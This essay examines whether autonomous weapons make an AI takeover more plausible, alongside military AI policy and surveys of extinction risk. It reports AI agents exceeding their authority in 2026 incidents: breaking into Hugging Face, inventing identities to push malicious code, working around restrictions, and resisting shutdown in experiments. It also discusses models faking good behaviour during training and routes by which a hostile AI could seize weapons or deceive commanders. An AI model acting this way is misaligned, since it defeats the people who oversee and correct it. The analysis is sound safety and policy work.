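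A drone with no radio also cannot pass a flaw or a bad order to other drones. Drones in a swarm can, but only as far as their communication link reaches. Programs that assign targets to a whole fleet have far more access, and CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover these programs.

A lasting rebellion would also require upkeep, because people charge, arm, repair and launch nearly all of these weapons. A sea mine can wait for years, but only because it does so little. Even so, a short revolt could kill a great many people before the batteries ran down, and a sufficiently capable AI might deceive people into maintaining its machines.

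No weapon publicly known to be in use has more than fragments of what this list requires. But the five requirements are linked, so their odds can't simply be multiplied. If each had a 10% chance of appearing in some future system and they were independent, all five would appear together in one system in 100,000. But a machine that planned well enough could use that ability to get access to other systems and arrange its own upkeep, and it would probably need a model of people to plan well at all. The chance of getting all five might then be closer to 10% than to 0.001%. These figures are invented, but they show why the list, though good evidence about the drones in Ukraine, is poor evidence about much more capable machines.

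### Why specialists keep the two fears apart

Zachary Kallenborn wrote his Brookings article soon after the UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, when headlines compared the drone to the Terminator and people imagined sentient robots killing as they saw fit. He calls this "nonsense". He accepts that the Kargu-2 can probably attack on its own, whether or not it did so in Libya. But he argues that programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go are still far from general intelligence, and points out that a sticky note made an advanced vision program mistake an apple for an iPod.

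Kallenborn also counts a Confederate landmine from the American Civil War as autonomous. It was made of sheet iron, with a brass cap sealed in beeswax. So a weapon can have complete autonomy and no intelligence, and progress in one does not imply progress in the other. This is a strong argument against seeing the Kargu-2 as an early Terminator, but it does not show that armies will keep putting only simple programs into weapons. The apple example is also several years old, and many newer models have been released since.

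Other researchers separate the two fears because they think the fear of rebellion distracts from a more urgent danger. In July 2015 the computer scientist Toby Walsh helped publish an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by mid-August. The philosopher Jai Galliott objected, among other things, that the real worry was sentient robots. In *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, Walsh (2015) replied that the letter did not discuss sentience and that its case did not depend on it. He wrote that robots like the Terminator would be very bad, but so would "even stupid AI" in a weapon, such as swarms of armed quadcopters built from technology that was almost available in hardware stores. The price of the minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia suggests he was right that the technology would be cheap.

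Sentience is a slightly misleading criterion, though, because none of the five requirements involves it. Walsh's reply works just as well with "able to plan a revolt" in place of "sentient", since a swarm does not need that ability either.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, well known for his work on keeping advanced AI under control, made a similar argument the same year. The World Economic Forum had asked him to write about what would happen if machines outsmarted people, but most of his piece in *What if* (Russell, 2015) is about weapons that would not need to be smarter than people. He expects very small flying robots that are cheap and hard to shoot down, and larger vehicles that could carry millions of them to a target and kill on a scale comparable to nuclear weapons. Terrorists could use them to kill enormous numbers of people, and dictators could use them to keep a population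 in fear.

Small robots are dangerous in large numbers because somebody could launch a million of them without the commanders and food that a million soldiers need, and without the risk that some might refuse to massacre civilians. If one in ten killed a person, 100,000 people would die, with every robot working as its user intended. Russell concludes that people would be "utterly defenceless", which may be too strong, because he also notes that range and endurance fall as the robots get smaller. No army has fielded anything on this scale. But his scenario requires far smaller advances than a machine revolt does, and a reliable off switch wouldn't prevent it, because the attacker would control the switch.

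Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the United Nations expert talks on autonomous weapons, said that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." The remark seems to come from late 2017, when the expert group first met, though people often date it to 2018. Gill was asking people not to dramatise the subject, and as a chairman who needed sceptical governments to agree, he had an interest in keeping the discussion calm. Williams, in *UN Autonomous Weapons Chief Declares Killer Skynet Robots Won’t Rule Over Humans*, found this only partly comforting, because the outcome then depends on the morals of the humans in charge, who could include a dictator like the one Russell describes.

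Films may still affect what the public thinks of the weapons. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018. They asked Americans about the science fiction they had watched, including films with frightening armed machines, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered the film questions first, so that the films would be on their minds. People who had watched more such films were more opposed to the weapons, and the connection was stronger among heavy viewers who had answered those questions first.

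The effect of the question order is the better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order but not what people had watched. People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The experiment also doesn't show whether the films misled anyone. Someone could start to worry about autonomous weapons because of *The Terminator* and later find better reasons in Russell's arguments.

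### General-purpose models go to war

For armed forces as a whole, it is no longer safe to assume, as these arguments mostly do, that narrow programs will run the weapons while anything more general stays in the laboratory. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of their campaign in early 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with part of that speed. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was using it to support the bombing.

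A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working in parallel around the clock would have almost half an hour for each target, so the rate alone does not prove that people merely approved whatever the software proposed. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks in the AFP report how anyone can make sure that an operator is using his own judgement rather than rubber-stamping. The Patriot crews of 2003 had far fewer decisions to make and still trusted the computer too much.

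The most public argument about putting general-purpose models into weapons began when Anthropic, negotiating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not dictate military operations. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) summarises both positions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give way on 26 February 2026.

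The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation later that month, and on 27 August she ruled that it was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. A narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

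Anthropic's objection to supplying models for fully autonomous weapons was that they might make mistakes, not that they might rebel. In its public statement, the company called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But it said that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. It also said that it had offered to help the department improve their reliability, and that the department had not accepted. This objection leaves open the possibility of selling Claude for such weapons later. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own products, and a reputation for caution may help it sell them, but here it was arguing against an immediate sale.

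The government claimed to be worried about sabotage by Anthropic. Its lawyers told the court in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and wrote that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But if the Pentagon cannot inspect a model well enough to rule out a hidden instruction from the supplier, it presumably cannot rule out a hidden goal that the supplier never intended, whichever company made the model. Neither the lawyers nor the judge drew this conclusion.

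### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, several groups of AI agents (programs that use general-purpose models to carry out long tasks with little supervision) took actions that nobody had authorised. None of these incidents involved weapons, but the agents showed some of the abilities that fielded weapons lack.

In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published its findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

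METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. If that is right, the incident is closer to specification gaming than to rebellion, because the agents were pursuing a better result on their assigned task and used another company's computers, Hugging Face's, as a means to it.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts a smaller case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of a hacking test. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. The project's human maintainer refused. Within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute had ended the runs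 and isolated the machines.

The 8% comes from tests in which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off, so it does not estimate how often such agents misbehave in ordinary use. The institute found no resulting harm and concluded that the agent had not directly escaped from the secure test environment. Still, on 9 October Anthropic described unplanned behaviour in which its models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Several of these cases happened during regular use, though the company said that the effects were minimal.

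Eurasia Review's article adds a deadline to the usual idea of loss of control. The people responsible must be able to contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. By that standard the British institute kept control, since an hour was soon enough. OpenAI did worse, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that it did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. An hour would have been much too long in the imagined battle between two squadrons of uncrewed boats.

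### The weapon, the model or the whole system

The distinction between today's weapons and general AI holds for the weapon itself. It is less secure for the models, and it may not hold for a military system that combines weapons and models.

| Requirement | The Zaporizhzhia drone | The agents in the 2026 incidents | An army that links a general-purpose model to its weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that outlasts the mission | No, it explodes | Not shown; they seem to have pursued their assigned task | Possible, if the model runs continuously |
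| A model of the people in charge | No | In part; one invented identities to persuade a human reviewer | Yes, to the extent that the model has one |
| Long-range planning | No | For hours or days | As good as the model's |
| Access to other systems | No | Yes, through the internet | Yes, because commanders want it |
| Self-maintenance | No | No, they ran on computers that others could shut off | Soldiers do the work |

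The right-hand column describes a possible arrangement, but there is no public report of an army giving a general-purpose model authority to fire. Such a system could meet most of the requirements for a rebellion even though no single weapon in it does. The model would do the planning, and the network would give it access to the weapons. Soldiers would keep charging and arming the drones as part of their job, and might not know anything was wrong until the drones attacked. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, which no drone has been shown to do.

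There are good reasons to doubt that the incidents point towards a revolt. All the agents seem to have been working on their tasks, however recklessly, and the people running them eventually stopped them. An army would presumably control access to weapons more strictly than a laboratory controls access to the internet. But OpenAI had also meant its agents to be isolated, and an army at war would very likely loosen its rules at some point to act faster.

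So a weapon's connections may matter more than its intelligence. A clever drone with one warhead and no radio can do limited harm, but someone who can send targets over a network can direct a thousand much simpler drones. "You set the target and they do the rest," said the Ukrainian officer who uses Swarmer's software. He meant a human commander, but the drones would probably need little modification to take targets from a language model. The practical safeguard would be a rule, which the model could not change or bypass, about which orders it could send without a person's approval.

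## Whether a hostile general AI would gain from existing weapons

An army that linked a general-purpose model to its drones would give the model something no single drone has, a way to direct many weapons at once. The fear of Skynet goes a good deal further than that. Stated carefully, it has four premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI system with abilities well beyond human ones in many fields.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival, or with people staying in control.
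3. It can reach weapons, or the people who command them.
4. The weapons make a decisive difference, so that without them it would fail or find success much harder.

Most writing on AI takeover is about whether anyone will build an AI capable of it and what goals that AI would have. People who agree on both questions can still disagree about whether drones and robot boats would help it.

### Carlsmith's argument for a power-seeking AI

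The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defends the first two premises unusually carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve. They needn't be better than people at everything, so they could fall short of AGI.

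His case that such systems are possible rests partly on the physical limits of the brain. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles in that time. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. He expects governments and companies to have strong incentives to build these systems because they would be very useful. The comparison with the brain is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a natural upper limit. But it doesn't show when anyone will exceed human ability, and cycles per second are a poor measure of thought.

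Carlsmith relies on two further claims to explain why an AI might have hostile goals. He argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire it whether its task is to cure diseases or to corner a market. He also thinks developers will find it much harder to build a system that would never seek power in any situation than one that would but still looks attractive enough to use. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, he notes, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

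Testing might not catch a misaligned system. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a clever enough one could fake good behaviour during training and take power later. It would have to know whether it was in training or in use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition for Carlsmith's argument. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly have this awareness, but that is not evidence that they have goals worth hiding. Thorstad's objection also still applies, since one of a system's several goals may be to respect people's wishes.

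Carlsmith acknowledges weak points in a popular analogy, which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of humans. He answers that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Engineers also shape the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

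His argument must then move from AI systems that do great damage (more than a trillion dollars' worth, in his example) to systems that permanently disempower nearly everyone, and weapons could matter at that step.

### Getting control of the weapons

Whether an AI could reach weapons depends mostly on how people had deployed it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. Armed forces want more of all three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes JADC2, an American strategy for linking the sensors and forces of every service, in which AI sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This could bring a compromised model closer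 to the people who have the authority to launch weapons, though it doesn't give software that authority.

A hostile AI trying to take control of existing weapons would face mostly mundane obstacles. Many military networks have no connection to the internet, and some equipment is so old that modern software can't easily work with it. Until 2019, a system that carried messages for the American nuclear force ran on eight-inch floppy disks. But isolated networks can still be breached. The Stuxnet worm got into an isolated Iranian uranium plant around 2009, probably on a USB stick, and destroyed centrifuges.

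Many military systems also can't exchange data with one another. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, was still recommending that the Pentagon identify and address the main challenges to its joint network. An AI that wrote software well could probably translate between incompatible formats faster than contractors do, but it still couldn't send orders to a drone without an antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

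A hostile AI could get round much of this by deceiving the commanders. In 2024 criminals used faked video of senior colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Armies authenticate important orders with codes, which makes forgery harder. But an AI that already advised a headquarters wouldn't need to forge an order, because it could influence what the officers saw. The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a picture of the sky that their computer had got wrong by accident.

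### The people a usurper needs

The argument that autonomous weapons would help a hostile AI starts from the fact that anyone seizing power by force has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the elite units they relied on refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Keeping such a plot secret is also hard. Suppose it needs 100 officers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

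$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With 500 officers it is under 1%. An AI would be in a weaker position than a general, because it has no body and no claim on anyone's loyalty.

Autonomous weapons would largely free a hostile AI from needing human operators. It would need a crew to use a captured tank, but it might need only the right passwords and keys to use a fleet of networked drones. These weapons are controlled through software, which is likely to be the area where an AI is strongest.

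The opposing view is that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't need existing autonomous weapons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that secretly spreads tiny factories across the world to produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out people. He added that such a machine could probably think of something more effective. It might also use less exotic means, such as an engineered disease or drones bought from factories that didn't know who the customer was. On this view, armies that had never bought autonomous weapons would be no safer from such an AI.

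### Far above human ability, and slightly above it

The two sides seem to disagree about how capable the AI would be. An AI that surpassed people as much as people surpass chimpanzees could presumably solve problems of access and supply that look very hard today, so existing arsenals would at most save it some time. An AI only slightly better than the best officers, engineers and hackers would face the same difficulties as any army.

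Suppose this slightly superhuman AI takes over 10,000 reusable drones, and 5% of them crash or break down on each flight, with nobody to repair them. About half are left after 14 flights, and about a tenth after 45, which takes 15 days at three flights a day. The ammunition would probably run out much sooner. Small quadcopters also need a fresh battery after well under an hour of flight. The AI would have to win quickly or get people to keep supplying it, while soldiers it hadn't deceived attacked its airfields and cut the power to its data centres.

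A hostile AI might still gain from existing weapons. Like most dictators, it could threaten people into keeping the economy running rather than kill everyone. It could also use drones to guard the computers it ran on.

A hostile general AI might also benefit from running many copies of itself. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. But they would need robots, weapons or human allies to act in the physical world, so existing weapons could be very useful to them.

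Some invented numbers show how the usefulness of the weapons could depend on the AI's ability:

| The AI's ability | Chance of takeover with no autonomous forces to capture | Chance with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the best humans | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| Slightly above the best humans | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Far above | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

In this example the weapons matter most for the slightly superhuman AI, so a lot depends on how long AI stays at that level. Badly guarded fleets might be a danger for many years if AI's abilities rise slowly, but perhaps only for months if they rise fast. A patient AI could also behave well until it no longer needed anyone's weapons. Waiting would be risky, however, because its developers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model, and nobody knows how such a system would weigh that risk. Claims that today's drones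 are irrelevant to a takeover, or that a takeover would depend on them, are therefore both too confident.

### Aguirre's essay

Many people who worry about existential risk have had little interest in autonomous weapons, and Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, tried to change that. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the weapons. His case doesn't require a machine to steal an arsenal. It starts from a list of parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI:

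- A race to build them is both natural and dangerous.
- Armed forces and governments will certainly be involved with the weapons, and may well be involved with AGI.
- Developers are likely to keep their work secret.
- Both raise serious questions about who is responsible for what the system does.
- People may be unable to predict or control them.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

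The parallel about competence is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful. Better engineering would have saved the Tornado's crew, but a government may use a more accurate weapon more often.

Aguirre expects the weapons to become less predictable as they improve. A commander wants to know what his own weapons will do, which favours simple, fixed rules, but an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict, which favours improvisation. Once weapons mostly fight other weapons, both armies have reason to give up predictability, and Aguirre fears that the weapons would then react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. The two aims don't conflict quite as sharply as he suggests, since a drone could choose its route at random within an area its owner had fixed. The enemy couldn't predict the route, but the owner could still rely on the boundary. That wouldn't help much with a choice like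 whether to fire first.

Aguirre argues that arms races are very easy to lose and very difficult to win. A country loses if it falls behind, but it also loses if every country keeps up and they all end up in greater danger. The invented scores below show how that can happen.

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
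| **Country A races** | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 2, when both would have scored 3 if neither had raced. A commenter pressed Aguirre on this because he had seemed to suggest that countries would stop racing once they recognised their common interest. Here, both sides can recognise it and still fail to cooperate. Aguirre replied that he had worded the point unclearly.

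Other objections concerned Aguirre's claim that small anti-personnel drones could be weapons of mass destruction. He supposed that a drone might cost $100, that half would kill someone, and that delivery would double the price, which comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. A sceptical commenter replied that drones this cheap fly only about 100 metres. Better drones, flying at 20 kilometres an hour, would still need half an hour to cover ten kilometres, giving people time to hear the alarm by phone or social media and take shelter. The commenter added that building hundreds of thousands of drones would take a substantial industry. Aguirre answered that this assumed limited progress by the attackers, and that he was more worried about smaller states than about terrorists working alone.

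Aguirre's figures also give reason to doubt that such drones could exterminate humanity. Killing eight billion people at his rates would take 16 billion drones and $3.2 trillion. That is only somewhat more than the world's armed forces spent in 2024, but Ukraine, one of the largest producers of military drones, makes a few million a year and would need thousands of years to make that many. Aguirre wrote in the comments that, at least in the medium term, weapons that couldn't reproduce themselves would risk causing a global catastrophe mainly by setting off a nuclear war.

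In his essay, he also gives most weight to that danger. He cites estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, with one to seven billion deaths in the first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, the expected deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million. The sceptical commenter thought a tenth too pessimistic, since losing fewer soldiers in the first clash might make escalation less likely. He noted that about 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, so a 25% reduction would save some 650,000 lives over three decades.

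If there is a 10% chance of a war that would kill four billion people, however, the expected death toll is 400 million, and raising that chance by less than 0.2% would cancel the saving. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether the weapons make such a war more or less likely, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Military competition and unsafe AI

Weapons could also make a hostile AI more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, when one country develops a new military use of AI, others feel they must quickly match it. A government under that pressure may use a system before it is safe.

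In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how politicians and companies use the AI race to argue against safety rules. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it fails even as national security policy, partly because technical leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In the long term, he expects competition to push countries into deploying AGI they can't control.

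If leads are so short, a country that races alone won't score 4 for long. Each country would do better to hold back if the lasting value of racing alone fell below 3 and it trusted the other to hold back too. A country without that trust would still race, because being left behind scores only 1.

Abiri's figures compare the general performance of models, which may be a poor guide to military strength. Some supporters of racing would say that a lead of a few months is enough if the leader can use AGI to stop others from catching up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses a proposed response called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. The threat might deter such attempts, but carrying it out could start a war.

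Smaller wars might add to the pressure. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that an army in a hurry may accept a less safe system, and that a state running short of capable people may give AI wider permissions. In a war zone, outsiders would also find it harder to notice that an AI was out of control, trace the cause, and get in to shut it down. They call this the most speculative of their hypotheses. It depends on fairly weak states or armed groups getting hold of very capable AI, and they accept that an army in danger might prefer a weapon it understands. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and still bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, which gives that objection some support.

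The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the racing argument better. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and whatever the terms, that speed suggests that one cautious supplier can't do much alone. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in the civilian market, where a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

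### A few people with obedient machines

Soldiers can also thwart human usurpers by refusing orders, which an army of machines that always obeyed would not do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take over, but an AGI that reliably did what certain people wanted would give those people unparalleled power, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. A commenter on Aguirre's essay thought one of the most troubling effects of autonomous weapons might be that they let autocratic governments survive without popular support. If such a regime became worldwide and permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody had lost control of a machine.

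This claim differs from the fear of rebellion because the weapons do what their users intend and the hostile goals are human. It also requires much less capable technology. Drones that could do little more than find and attack people in a street might be enough to put down an uprising, without any AI having to plan anything. For the next few years at least, a human seizure of power with machine forces seems more likely than an AI rebellion, because people have attempted many coups and no AI is known to have attempted one.

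Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Making weapons more obedient protects a commander from them but leaves the public exposed to a commander who misuses them. Aguirre describes this as a problem of insubordination. A weapon that could refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legitimate one, such as a recall, while a weapon that couldn't refuse would remove an existing barrier to atrocities. The sceptical commenter replied that the difficulty of this choice is no argument against building the weapons, because their makers might choose well. That reply doesn't account for somebody planning a coup, who would want weapons that couldn't refuse.

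Governments could instead require several independent officials to approve any large use of the weapons. That would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consent now provides, without relying on machines to judge their orders. It would work only if people planning a coup couldn't change the software that checks for the approvals.

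## What surveys and statements on AI extinction risk show

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. People often cite figures like this, known as "P(doom)", as evidence that specialists take the idea of hostile machines seriously. Some are one person's guess, like Hubinger's, and others are medians or averages from surveys and forecasting panels. They refer to different events over different periods, and almost none are about weapons.

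Some newspapers soon misreported the period of Hubinger's estimate, which was ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it correctly in the article, but the summary at the top says "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) puts the deadline at 2030. They had probably confused the estimate with a remark by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. He had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

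### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted averages come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the latest results, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026.

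*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account from Portfolio, describes a survey by AI Impacts. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The central question was what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

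The question has no deadline, and it covers more than extinction, including a future in which everybody stayed alive but machines permanently ran the world. AI Impacts also put two variants of the question to other respondents. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less.

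Most people still cite the previous wave, from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. They gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly assigned groups, and also asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

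| What the 2023 survey asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Machines better than people at every task lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% |

Researchers who were asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than those who were asked about extinction from AI advances in general. These results are logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. A survey that asked about extinction through autonomous weapons might get high estimates for the same reason.

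In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, while the mean is their total divided by their number. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

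0, 0, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 5, 10, 20, 50, 80

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real survey. The last two researchers account for 130 of the 178 points. Without them, the mean would fall to 5.3%, but the median would still be 5%.

People can quote the mean to alarm or the median to reassure. Both figures are accurate, but the answers varied too widely for either to describe a shared opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 2023 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

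The example also suggests caution about the latest wave, in which the median doubled from 5% to 10% while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when opinion has moved only a little. If two of the eleven researchers in the example had answered 10% instead of 5%, the group's median would also have doubled, but its mean would have risen by less than one point.

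### Who answers

A survey with a 10% response rate can overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose AI Impacts invited 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 would put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If 15% of those 300 replied and only 8% of the rest did, the survey would get 45 replies from worried researchers and 56 from the others. Worried researchers would make up about 45% of the sample but 30% of those invited.

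Nobody knows whether worried people are more likely to reply. The organisers of the 2023 survey found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, but they couldn't measure how worried the non-respondents were. The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because their staff now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

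A self-selected audience can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a meeting at Harvard where the organisers asked nearly the same question as AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%. Most of the gap between the two surveys probably came from who decided to attend, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years had passed. AI Impacts' sample is much better because it starts from a list of published authors.

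Wording can matter as much as selection. In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half estimated the chance for a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction encourages people to treat it as a real possibility. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that all four versions of the question in 2023 produced similar medians, 5% or 10%. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, but all four versions mentioned extinction, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

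AI researchers express much less concern about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Portfolio cites another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern about AI in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about something that happens every day.

### Superforecasters and experts

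AI researchers have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups for its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments.

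According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion would bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement, but for most risks it didn't. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at about 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, the figures were 2.1% and 12%.

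The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI, chosen because they disagreed so strongly. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that after weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was about 20%. Ignorance of the opposing arguments probably doesn't explain the gap, since it persisted after so much discussion. The two sides also found few events that could happen before 2030 and bring their estimates much closer.

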